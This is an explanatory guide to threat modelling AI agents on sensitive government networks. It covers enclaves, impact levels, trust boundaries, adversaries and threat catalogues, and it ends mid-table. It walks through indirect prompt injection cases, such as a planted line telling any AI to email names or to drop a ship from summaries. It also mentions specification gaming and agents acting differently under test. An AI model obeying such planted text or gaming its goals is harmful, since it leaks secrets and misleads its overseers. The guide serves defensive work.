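# Threat modelling for AI agents in sensitive government environments

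## Agents, government enclaves and threat models

Threat modelling means writing down what a system must protect, who or what could harm it, how, and what defences are in place. Software engineers have done this since the late 1990s, mostly for systems whose behaviour follows from their code. The method suits AI agents less well. In an AI agent, a language model plans steps and carries them out through tools such as search, code execution or mail. The agent can take different steps from one day to the next, even if its code has not changed, because it has read different documents.

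Governments now run AI on networks that hold protected data, from personnel files to intelligence reports, and have begun to run agents there too. A threat model helps the authorising official decide whether an agent may operate on such a network. This official is a named person who is accountable for the risk that remains.

In Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, President Trump directed US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not change the legal definition of the technology or the wording of existing statutes and contracts, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both terms side by side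 on agency websites.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. In an agent, ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does everything else. It holds the passwords and access keys, runs the tools and assembles the model's input.

On each turn of the loop, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read in that turn: the operator's standing instructions, the task, any documents, and the results of earlier steps. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings, such as a search for fuel deliveries to a certain port. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context. The loop repeats with the longer context until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Many agents also have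 a memory, a store of notes that the harness saves during one task and loads into the context of a later one.

Instructions and documents reach the model as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but nothing in how the models work guarantees that they will, and a model sometimes follows a sentence in a document as a command, which is called prompt injection. The harness offers some protection because every action has to pass through it, and a programmer can write it to refuse a tool call no matter what text the model produced.

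A hypothetical agent on a Secret-level network, referred to here as the example agent, uses a commercial vendor's model to read 2,000 reports a day, search a document store, draft summaries and send internal mail. An analyst using the same model through a chat window would paste in a report, read the summary and decide what to do with it. The analyst could catch an error, or a detail that the next reader should not see, before passing the summary on. The example agent sends the mail itself, so such mistakes reach other people's inboxes before anyone has reviewed the summary.

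Restoring the analyst's check would take about 67 hours a day for 2,000 reports at two minutes each, which is full-time work for more than eight people. Without that check, ten faulty summaries would go out every day at an error rate of one in 200.

Agents also widen the range of possible damage. A chatbot with no tools can mislead its user, and its operator can mishandle what the user typed. An agent can disclose anything its credentials give it access to, change records, send messages in an office's name, or tie up a shared service with thousands of requests. Its errors can also compound, because the result of a bad step becomes context for the next, and a bad note in memory can affect work weeks later.

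*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) compares AI models in government with human insiders. Under the US definitions it draws on, an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security, whether on purpose or not. The comparison is useful because it covers careless disclosures as well as deliberate ones, so it does not depend on what, if anything, the model intends.

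### Enclaves and sensitivity levels

An enclave is all or part of a government network, with its own boundary, its own access rules and a limit on how sensitive its data can be. The US military has three main networks: NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for Secret and JWICS for Top Secret.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government data that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard, or to share only under restrictions. Tax records and export-controlled drawings are typical examples. The classified levels are above CUI, and US rules grade them by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Britain uses OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Australia has a further level, PROTECTED, below SECRET. The national levels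 do not correspond exactly, which complicates the use of any agent that handles allied reports.

The US Department of Defense has a separate scale for cloud services, the Impact Level (IL). A level reflects the sensitivity of the data and the harm that would follow if the data leaked, changed without permission or became unavailable. The definitions below come from the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), published by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the department's cloud security rules.

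| Level | Data the service may hold | How defence users usually connect |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, and low-sensitivity unclassified information that is not CUI | Internet |
| IL4 | CUI and other mission data | NIPRNet |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection than IL4 gives, and unclassified data from national security systems | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Private connections to SIPRNet, or other approved circuits |

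The impact levels skip 1 and 3 because DISA merged them into 2 and 4. The authorising official responsible for the data decides whether a given set of CUI needs IL4 or IL5, which is partly a matter of judgement.

"IL7" is not a level on this scale. DISA limits the guide to data up to Secret and leaves missions above that to other policies. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor's summary of the December 2025 revision, lists the same four levels, the highest being IL6. Pistillo and colleagues, citing a department announcement, nevertheless write of models in "IL6 and IL7 network environments", where IL7 presumably means systems above Secret. A reviewer who sees the label should ask which policy and which set of controls apply, because the number alone does not identify either.

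An Impact Level also applies only to a hosting service, not to the agent that runs on it. DISA approves each cloud service individually, and software that a vendor builds on an approved service needs its own assessment. A threat model should also record the limits of the approved service itself. IL6 providers must run dedicated infrastructure that their other customers do not share, but DISA expects it to be "an exact or close copy" of the commercial product. Isolation reduces the number of people who can reach a flaw in that product but does not remove the flaw. The scheme covers availability less thoroughly than secrecy. DISA checks availability only against a general federal baseline, so an office that needs more has to write it into the contract.

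To read a document, a person needs clearance and a reason connected with their job. Officials call the second requirement need-to-know. Special access programmes apply it most strictly, with a separate list of approved people for each programme. Agents make this requirement harder to enforce. The easiest way to make the example agent useful to every analyst is to give it access to the whole document store, but then it can read more than any of its users may. The harness then has to check each request to keep summaries within need-to-know, and it may not do so.

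All these rules rely on correct labels, and many labels are wrong. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an Air Force notice that reported high error rates and frequent over-classification in the present system, where hundreds of officials make the original decisions by hand. In October 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered a pilot of AI tools for this work. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said automation could reduce mislabelling but could also spread mistakes faster. He also warned of aggregation, where an adversary works out a sensitive fact from many separately declassified pieces. The example agent routinely combines information in a similar way. It could turn forty correctly labelled reports into a summary that deserves a higher marking than any of them, and a harness that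 copies the highest marking among the sources would miss this.

The rules for moving data between networks depend on the direction. Moving data up, from a less sensitive network to a more sensitive one, is easier, and agencies often use a one-way link, a device built so that nothing can travel back. Moving data down requires a release decision. Either a person reviews the material, or a filtering system called a cross-domain solution checks it against fixed rules on format, markings and content. Free-flowing prose is hard to filter this way because a paraphrase can reveal a secret without using any word on a watch list.

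Some enclaves have no network link to the outside. This air gap closes many routes out, but text still comes in. Intelligence reports often begin as web pages, intercepted messages or foreign documents written by people outside the government. The vendor's model and its updates also have to come from outside.

### The present scale of use

The largest public example is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives US Department of Defense staff access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, and that all three models are cleared for IL5. Anthropic's Claude was due to join them before the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use.

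Use of generative AI in the department has grown fast. About 80,000 people used it when the second Trump administration took office. On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The same week, another senior official gave a higher figure of more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A weekly count cannot exceed a running total, so Mazol's figure was probably older, or the two officials counted different things.

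Most of these people use a chat window. The numbers for agents are rougher. A senior official said in the spring of 2026 that staff had created 100,000 agents on the platform, and Pistillo and colleagues report that such agents may work with IL5 data. The official counted every agent created, whether or not it was in regular use, and many may be little more than a saved set of instructions. Still, no office could write a separate threat model for each of 100,000 agents, so reviewers would have to model the platform and a handful of common designs, then look individually at agents with unusual access. Harper also quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents and maps their workflows.

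Commercial models are also already used on classified networks. In September 2026 the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An agent on a Secret network can therefore lose its model, and with it much of the evidence from earlier testing, for reasons unrelated to the agent's performance. Mazol said that the department would spread frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, across SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes. Much less information is public about which tools the models there can use.

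Allied governments have published less about agents than the United States has. Australia tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in more than 50 agencies in the first half of 2024. That July, it announced a Top Secret cloud with Amazon Web Services for its defence and intelligence agencies. Both came before the current generation of agents, but they put a commercial supplier in much the same position as in the United States.

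### The vocabulary and the four questions

Security specialists use a few everyday words in narrow senses. An asset is anything worth protecting. On the example agent's network, assets include the reports, the identity of a human source, the accuracy of a summary that a commander will act on, and the search service that other offices share. A threat is anything that could harm an asset, such as a foreign intelligence service, a careless administrator or the agent's own error. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat cause harm. A control is a measure that removes the weakness, blocks the path to it, or detects and limits the damage. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place.

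Suppose a foreign intelligence service plants an instruction in a public document that it expects analysts to collect. The instruction is for any AI that reads it to email the names in a certain file to a wide distribution list. The names are the asset and the foreign service is the threat. The two vulnerabilities are that the model may follow the instruction and that the mail tool accepts any internal address. A control on the mail tool, such as a fixed list of permitted recipients, works even if the model follows the instruction. A residual risk remains because someone on the permitted list may have no need to know the names.

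A weakness matters only if a threat can reach it. A flaw in a web browsing tool poses no risk to an agent without a browser. Controls can also create new assets. If the harness logs everything the model reads, the log gives investigators a record of what happened, but it is also a second copy of the enclave's Secret reports that needs protection.

The security engineer Adam Shostack popularised four plain questions as a frame for this work. For the example agent they might go like this:

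1. What are we building? The team lists the model, the harness, the document store, the mail tool, the memory, every account the agent uses and every route by which text comes in or goes out.
2. What can go wrong? The team follows each route and asks what an attacker, an accident or the agent itself could do there. The planted sentence belongs here, and so does a summary that drops the word "unconfirmed".
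3. What will we do about it? For each problem the team picks a control, changes the design, or records that it proposes to accept the risk. Taking away the mail tool is a legitimate answer.
4. Did we do it well? Testers try the attacks against the finished system, and someone outside the team looks for routes that the team missed.

Teams rarely go through the questions once and in order. If testers manage to extract names through the mail tool, the team goes back to its list of controls. When the vendor releases a new model version, the testers have to try the old attacks again.

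## How the threat model is built

A team builds a threat model in seven steps. It sets the scope, lists the assets, draws the data flows, marks the trust boundaries, names the adversaries, looks for threats at each boundary, and writes down what it found. Later steps use the results of earlier ones, so an early omission affects the rest of the model. For example, if the diagram leaves out the agent's memory, the team will not look for threats there.

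### Scope, and whether to use an agent at all

The scope statement names the task, the network, the users, the tools, the model version, and anything the team will leave to other assessments. Before writing it, the team should ask whether an agent should do this task at all. Refusing at this point wastes the least work, because nobody has built anything yet.

The example agent has ordinary alternatives. Fixed rules could route reports by region and subject, or analysts could use the same model through a chat window and send their own mail. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers a test for such cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes an NCSC specialist as saying that if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk left after mitigation, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

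A team can also ask the question about each tool separately. Reading, searching and drafting change little outside the agent, while sending a message can irreversibly disclose a secret. If the office still keeps the mail tool because night-shift duty officers need the summaries within minutes, the team should record that reason, since it has to justify the remaining risk.

The most direct official advice comes from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber defence agency, announced on 1 May 2026 that it and five partner agencies had released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. In the text published by Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, the agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data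 or critical systems. They also say that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and that dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

Read literally, the advice rules out the example agent, because a Secret report is sensitive. Yet the US military plans to use AI on classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published the same month by the War Department (the Department of Defense's newer name), lists eight companies that will deploy AI on IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) explains IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The National Security Agency, one of the six organisations that wrote the guidance, is part of the department.

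The announcement covers AI in general and does not specify how much of it will act as agents. In March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that Google's agents would start on unclassified networks, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret". Counts of existing agents are hard to interpret. The department wrote in May that GenAI.mil had hundreds of thousands of agents, but in September an official told Vincent that the platform did not let them build agents or connect it to their inbox.

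The agencies urge caution mainly because agents are hard to test. Agents may behave differently when they are being tested. Existing tests only partly reproduce real conditions, and small changes of wording can change their results. The agencies think this makes reliable validation nearly impossible. Standards are also immature, and rules written for human staff do not always apply to software. Until testing and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This matters especially for secrets, because disclosure is almost impossible to reverse.

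The argument for deployment is that waiting is also risky. Army officials say that adversaries already use AI against the United States and that it is too powerful to leave aside, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. According to Lawrence, the Pentagon also blamed outdated paperwork procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission, in the memo behind its pilot of AI for classification. The department says GenAI.mil has cut many tasks from months to days, though the announcement gives no measurements.

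Army Cyber Command's practice falls between the two positions. Its task force, set up in April 2026, trains agents for narrow roles in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. Human operators check and retrain the agents before they work in the Army's part of the defence network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none had "strayed to this point" and that the command would loosen the guardrails step by step. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a similar gradual release of access. But Eubank's account covers six months at most and comes from the organisation that runs the agents.

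The agencies and the military therefore disagree mostly about where to start. The agencies would begin with harmless tasks, while the military begins with narrow tasks on sensitive networks. Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with the data it reads, so the military's approach is defensible as long as the permissions stay narrow. An official who approves the example agent is departing from the advice of six allied agencies, so the scope statement should give the reason, the less capable tools the team rejected, and the event that would end the deployment.

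### Listing the assets

The asset list for the example agent starts with the reports and the document store. Teams more easily forget what the agent itself needs or creates: its standing instructions, account credentials, memory and logs, and the questions analysts ask it. A foreign service would learn from those questions what the office is trying to find out. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents attract attackers because the agents gather prompts, stored documents and access keys in one place.

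For each asset, the team notes who owns it and whether secrecy, accuracy or availability matters most. An agent also has properties that a list of files does not capture. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) adds several, including goal integrity (the agent still pursues the objective it was given), authorisation integrity (its actions stay within the authority delegated to it) and oversight (supervisors can see what it does and stop it). If planted text makes the example agent leave one port out of every summary, the stored reports remain intact and nothing leaks, but the agent is no longer doing the job it was given.

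### Drawing the data flows and trust boundaries

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of element in a basic data-flow diagram: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. For the example agent, the external entities are the organisations that write reports, the analysts, the people who receive mail, the administrators and the vendor. The processes are the harness, the model, the search service and the mail tool. The data stores are the incoming queue, the document store, the memory and the log.

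A report written outside the enclave arrives over a one-way link and enters the queue. The harness adds it to the context alongside the standing instructions and any notes from memory. The model produces a search call, and the harness runs it and adds passages from the document store to the context. The model then drafts a summary and produces a mail call, and the mail tool delivers the message. The harness logs each step and may save a note to memory. On a separate route, the vendor sends in new model versions on approved media and receives fault reports.

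A trust boundary exists wherever data or commands pass between parts of the system that the office trusts differently. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a code audit of the agent software OpenClaw, uses three questions at each boundary: what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the step between them. Applying those questions to the example agent gives seven boundaries.

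| Boundary | What crosses, and who can influence it | What can follow | What handles the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside world to queue | Reports; anyone who can get text into a source | The text enters the enclave and waits to be read | Import filter on the one-way link |
| Stored text to context | Reports, search results and memory notes; outside writers and earlier tasks | Influence on everything the model produces next | Harness code that assembles the context |
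| User to harness | Requests; anyone with an account | Searches that use the agent's access | Login and access checks |
| Model to tools | Tool calls; anyone whose text is in the context | Searches, and mail in the office's name | Harness rules on tools and recipients |
| Mail tool to recipients | Summaries; anyone whose text is in the context | Disclosure, or a decision based on an error | Recipient list and marking check |
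| Harness to memory and log | Notes and copies of what the model read | Effects on later tasks, and a second store of secrets | Retention rules and access rights |
| Vendor to enclave, and back | Model versions coming in, fault reports going out | Changed behaviour in every task, or protected text leaving | Acceptance tests and release review |

Deciding where to draw a boundary takes judgement, and a misplaced one can hide a threat. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, marks eight boundaries and assumes that flows inside each one are secure, which saves work if the boundaries are right. If a team drew a single boundary around the example agent's whole installation, the document store and the context would both be inside it, and the team would never examine the flow between them. A better rule is to draw a boundary wherever different people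 can change what is on each side. Under that rule, everyone whose writing ends up in the document store counts as someone who can change it.

### Why the split between data and commands fails

Older threat-modelling methods assume that programs keep commands separate from data. In their diagrams, an arrow represents data flowing to a process, which follows its own code regardless of what the data contains. When input turns into a command, engineers treat it as a bug and fix it. Operating systems, for instance, can mark a region of memory as writeable or executable but never both, so an attacker who writes data there cannot run it as a program. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes this separation as one of the cornerstones of operating system security.

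Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into a form and the database runs it. Filters that tried to recognise malicious input did not solve this. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the solution was the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the structure of the command before any user input arrives, so the database cannot read the input as part of the command. The paper lists prompt injection alongside these older attacks, with its fix marked "open".

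The repair does not carry over because ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data. "Send this to the whole section" is a command if the analyst types it and a fact to report if it appears in an intercepted letter. The model receives both in the same stream of text and has been trained to follow instructions wherever they appear. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that if a model turns instructions and data into points in the same mathematical space, and nothing in its architecture enforces a separation, no training or prompt wording can prevent every prompt injection. The proof does not rule out defences that use a different architecture or controls outside the model.

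Developers can still make attacks less likely to succeed. They train models to put the operator first, mark documents with delimiters, and label each passage by its source. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a clear hierarchy of instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. An attacker with enough attempts can search automatically for wording that gets through.

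The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with less authority than the model can cause it to misuse its own. When drawing the diagram, the team should therefore assume that once an untrusted document has entered the context, its writer may have influenced every later tool call in that task, and should put any control that has to hold in the harness or the tools.

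Perfect separation would not prevent every attack either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the model obeys only its operator. A false report that a ship has docked in a different port contains no instruction, but it would still send the example agent's next search to the wrong place.

### Naming the adversaries

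The team records each adversary's access and resources, because an intelligence service may easily exploit a weakness that a careless analyst could not.

| Adversary | Access | Resources | What it might do to the example agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | None inside at first, but it can write material that analysts collect | Money, patience and similar models to practise on | Plant text that changes a summary or sends mail |
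| Malicious user | A valid account and knowledge of the office | Time for many attempts | Ask for documents that they may not open themselves |
| Careless user | A valid account | No hostile effort | Request a summary for a list that includes the wrong people |
| Compromised supplier | A component inside the installation, such as the search software | Whatever its attacker has | Alter search results or copy what passes through |
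| The vendor | Builds the model, ships updates and reads fault reports | Expert knowledge and control of the product | Change the model's behaviour without notice or keep protected text |
| The model itself | Everything that the harness allows | Speed, skill and wide reading | Finish a task by a route nobody intended |

Designers often skip this step or do only part of it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users control what an agent may do. Six had no threat model. Ten treated the agent as well-meaning but fallible and six treated third-party tools as adversaries, with some overlap, but only one treated the agent's provider as an adversary. Consumers may reasonably trust a company they have chosen, but a government office that cannot see how the vendor built the model has less reason to trust it, even if the office considers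 deliberate sabotage unlikely.

Analysts can list the model itself as a source of risk without deciding whether it has intentions. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST separates three new sources of risk: hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and untampered models whose behaviour still threatens secrecy, accuracy or availability. NIST's example of the last is specification gaming, where a model satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats its purpose. If the office scores the example agent on how few reports wait in the queue, the agent might clear the queue by writing one empty sentence about each report.

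Adversaries can also combine. A foreign service may recruit a user or break into a supplier, then use the access it gains together with text it has planted. Teams should add such a pair to the threat model when it opens an attack path that neither adversary has alone.

### Finding threats at each boundary

Seven boundaries and six adversaries make 42 combinations. Many need only a line explaining why the team set them aside. For the rest, the team works from catalogues of known threats, each of which has gaps in its coverage of agents.

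#### STRIDE

STRIDE, from Microsoft, is the most widely used threat modelling method. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat. A team applying it to the example agent's mail tool would ask whether someone could send mail that appears to come from the agent (spoofing), change a summary on its way out (tampering), send a message without leaving proof of who caused it (repudiation), reveal a secret (information disclosure), flood the mail system (denial of service) or gain the tool's powers without permission (elevation of privilege).

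The method makes a team look at every part of the diagram, but it depends on someone knowing what to look for. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three AI-adapted methods on a real business system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports, a job close to the example agent's. They compared the results with the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of ten risks for language model applications. The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, while the other two found it in all four AI-assisted processes. None of the three found supply-chain risks, excessive agency (a model having more power than its task needs), unsafe handling of the model's output, leaks of its standing instructions, or misinformation.

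This result comes from a single system, and the researchers did the matching themselves. But a plausible cause of the gaps is that an ordinary diagram shows where data goes and has no symbol for how much authority a process has or who built it. STRIDE also sorts attacks, so an honest mistake, such as dropping the word "unconfirmed", does not clearly fit any of its categories. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) similarly argues that STRIDE does not model emergent behaviour well. It also finds that PASTA, a method that follows an attacker through a system, assumes boundaries too fixed for software that adapts as it runs.

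*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category, A, to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. The category helps a team remember to check for these attacks, but it groups very different problems together, so the team still has to work out which boundary each one crosses.

#### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI. ATLAS is well suited to modelling attacks by foreign intelligence services or through compromised suppliers, and it gives testers concrete attacks to try. Huwyler (2025) argues in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* that its focus on malicious intent leaves out most failures that involve no attacker, such as a model becoming less accurate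 as the world changes.

OWASP's list for language model applications is short and easy to use, but it mostly covers single applications. Its newer Top 10 for Agentic Applications adds problems such as hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and failures that spread between agents. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates OWASP's coverage of tools and multiple agents as partial and ATLAS's as absent. It also gives Cisco's own framework full marks on every measure, so the ratings are a vendor's opinion. Both catalogues change often, so a team should record which edition it used.

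#### Academic taxonomies

Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and described each threat by four attributes: the part of the agent affected, the boundary crossed, the property violated and the type of agent researchers have tried it on. A planted instruction in one of the example agent's search results would cross the boundary between agent and tool, affect reasoning and violate authorisation integrity. The scheme separates where an attack enters from where it does harm, which a single list tends to merge.

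The fourth attribute shows how much evidence there is. In the 22 studies that had released code, data or other materials, most tests involved attacks on prompts, memory and tools, usually with a single agent. Long-running tasks, interactions between agents and people, and complex groups of agents received less attention. A team can therefore find published attacks for much of the example agent's design, but will have to build its own tests for damage that builds up through memory over several months.

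Huwyler's taxonomy has 53 threats in nine groups and includes failures without an attacker. Of 133 publicly reported AI incidents from 2025 classified under the taxonomy, 61% were misuse (which includes prompt injection), 27% were unreliable output and 5% were supply chain. Public reports contain little about classified networks, so these shares cannot be used as probabilities for the example agent. But they suggest that a team studying only attackers will miss a substantial part of what goes wrong.

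#### The Five Eyes categories

The Five Eyes agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario.

- **Privilege.** An agent that handles procurement has broad access to finance, mail and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow inherits that access, changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate. The example agent's access to the whole document store creates the same danger.
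- **Design and configuration.** A customer support agent checks permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the old answer. An attacker gets in through a third-party scheduling component and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In an enclave, an analyst who left a programme in the morning might still receive its material in the afternoon.
- **Behaviour.** An insider asks an agent to install security patches and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time, and the agent does both. The agencies also include misread goals, deception and abilities that nobody expected.
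- **Structural.** A small flaw makes several connected agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some then produce false output that others accept, and one picks a malicious tool. The example agent works alone, but it shares its search service and its mail system with other offices.
- **Accountability.** Several agents contribute to a wrong payment or record, and nobody can tell from the scattered logs which one caused it. Even a single agent can act differently on identical requests, so investigators may be unable to repeat the error.

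Most real incidents would fall under more than one category. The categories are useful mainly because two of them, structural and accountability, cover failures that may have no attacker and no single faulty part.

The agencies also advise operators to do threat modelling when they plan a deployment, using current lists from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, and to design controls for abilities that agents are still developing. Operators should fit those controls into existing security frameworks, rehearse their response to a compromised agent, arrange regular outside reviews of highly privileged designs and update the threat model as attackers change their methods. Developers should base their test scenarios on the threat model. The agencies concede that OWASP's language model list and ATLAS concentrate on weaknesses of the models, so some attacks unique to agents may be missing. To address this, they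 recommend that organisations share information about threats and build common taxonomies.

The agencies also consider it insufficient to analyse an agent one component at a time, because risks often emerge from the way components interact. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which can find accidents that happen even when each part works as designed. The team lists the losses it cannot accept and draws a diagram of who controls what. It then asks what would happen if each action came too early, too late, under the wrong conditions or not at all. The example agent does harm if it sends out a summary an hour before the source withdraws the report, or if it holds one back during a crisis. A search for attackers would probably miss both cases, because neither needs an adversary.

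A small team can use STRIDE at every boundary, check for omissions against the OWASP agentic list, and apply STPA to the few actions that could do serious damage. ATLAS is most useful once testers start planning attacks. On a classified network, the team also has to add threats that arise from its own rules, such as combining correctly labelled reports into something more sensitive.

### Writing the record

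The team writes one record for each path from an actor to an asset. Each record has nine fields. The record shown here uses invented details and covers a case in which a user of the example agent receives material from a programme they do not belong to.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Reports from a restricted programme that 30 named people may read |
| Actor | A malicious or careless user with a valid account |
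| Path | The user asks for a summary about a port. The harness searches with the agent's own account, restricted passages enter the context, the model uses them, and the mail tool delivers the result. |
| Preconditions | The document store holds the programme's reports, the agent's account can read them, and the harness does not check the user's own access. |
| Consequence | Secret material reaches someone without need-to-know, and the programme may have to treat a source as exposed. |
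| Control | The search service applies the user's access rights, so restricted passages never reach the context. |
| Evidence | Testers made 400 requests from 20 accounts outside the programme and received no restricted passage. The result lapses if the search service or the access lists change. |
| Residual risk | A report without the programme's label would pass the check. The team considers this unlikely but serious. |
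| Owner | The head of the analysis office maintains the control. The authorising official accepts or refuses the residual risk. |

The path depends on all three preconditions, so a control that removes any one of them breaks it. The office could also remove the programme's reports from the store or deny the agent's account access to them. Instructing the model to keep restricted material out of its summaries would leave all three preconditions in place and rely on the model to withhold passages already in its context.

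A control is only planned until there is evidence that it works, and the evidence field should state how much a test can prove. Access checks in ordinary code rarely fail at random. They fail for a particular account or kind of document, so the team learns more from 400 varied requests than from 4,000 similar ones. Even if failures were random, no failures in 400 attempts would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 0.75%, or 15 disclosures a day at 2,000 requests a day. The team can find further measures in control catalogues such as MITRE's SAFE-AI and NIST's overlays.

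The owner has to be a person or a post with the power to act. If the owner is listed as "the vendor" or "the AI team", nobody in the office has to respond when the access lists change and the test result lapses.

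## Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

In a direct prompt injection attack, a user types the hostile instruction, while in an indirect one, someone plants it in material the agent will read later, such as a report or a web page. The indirect form matters more in an enclave because the attacker does not need an account there.

### How a planted sentence becomes a command

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the example agent to leave a certain ship out of its summaries.

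1. The service adds a sentence to a public shipping notice, telling any AI that reads the notice to omit the ship.
2. A government collection system copies the notice, and the one-way link carries it into the enclave. The import filter finds no malware.
3. The harness adds the notice to the context, below the standing instructions and the analyst's request.
4. Software turns the whole context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers. Special markers show where the operator's text ends and the document begins, but the markers are tokens too.
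5. The model works out its next tokens from everything in the context. Training has made it likely to comply with requests, so a sentence that reads like a request can change what it produces.
6. The model drafts a summary without the ship, and the harness mails it. Nothing in the draft shows which sentence caused the omission.

The attack succeeds at the fifth step. The model has to infer from wording, position and formatting whether a passage is an order or a quotation, and the attacker chooses the wording and much of the formatting.

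A user may see no sign of a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. Text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its answer. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. A duty officer who relied on the example agent could miss a warning in the same way.

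### The confused deputy

A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, meaning it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. The more access it has, the more an attacker can do through it. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies cite an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of overly broad access.

Both insiders and outsiders can confuse the example agent, and each needs a different control. The search service can stop an insider, such as an analyst who asks for a restricted programme's reports, by applying the user's own access rights.

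That check does not help when the attacker is a foreign writer and the analyst is honest and fully cleared. The analyst is entitled to every document the attacker requests through the planted text, so the search service correctly allows the request. The harness also has to check whose text was in the context when the model produced the tool call. If outside text was present, the harness can refuse to send anything to a recipient the analyst did not name.

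Investigators face the same problem afterwards. The log shows a valid account, a valid agent and a permitted search. Unless the log also records what the model had read by then, they cannot trace the message back to the shipping notice.

### Sources of hostile text on a closed network

The Five Eyes guidance gives phishing emails and web search as examples of how hostile text reaches an agent. An agent on an air-gapped network may be exposed to neither, but an intelligence office deliberately collects foreign text, which could also contain hostile instructions.

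| Source | Who can write in it | How it reaches the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign documents and intercepted messages | The foreign service, and anyone who expects it to be watching | Collectors translate the text and file it as a report |
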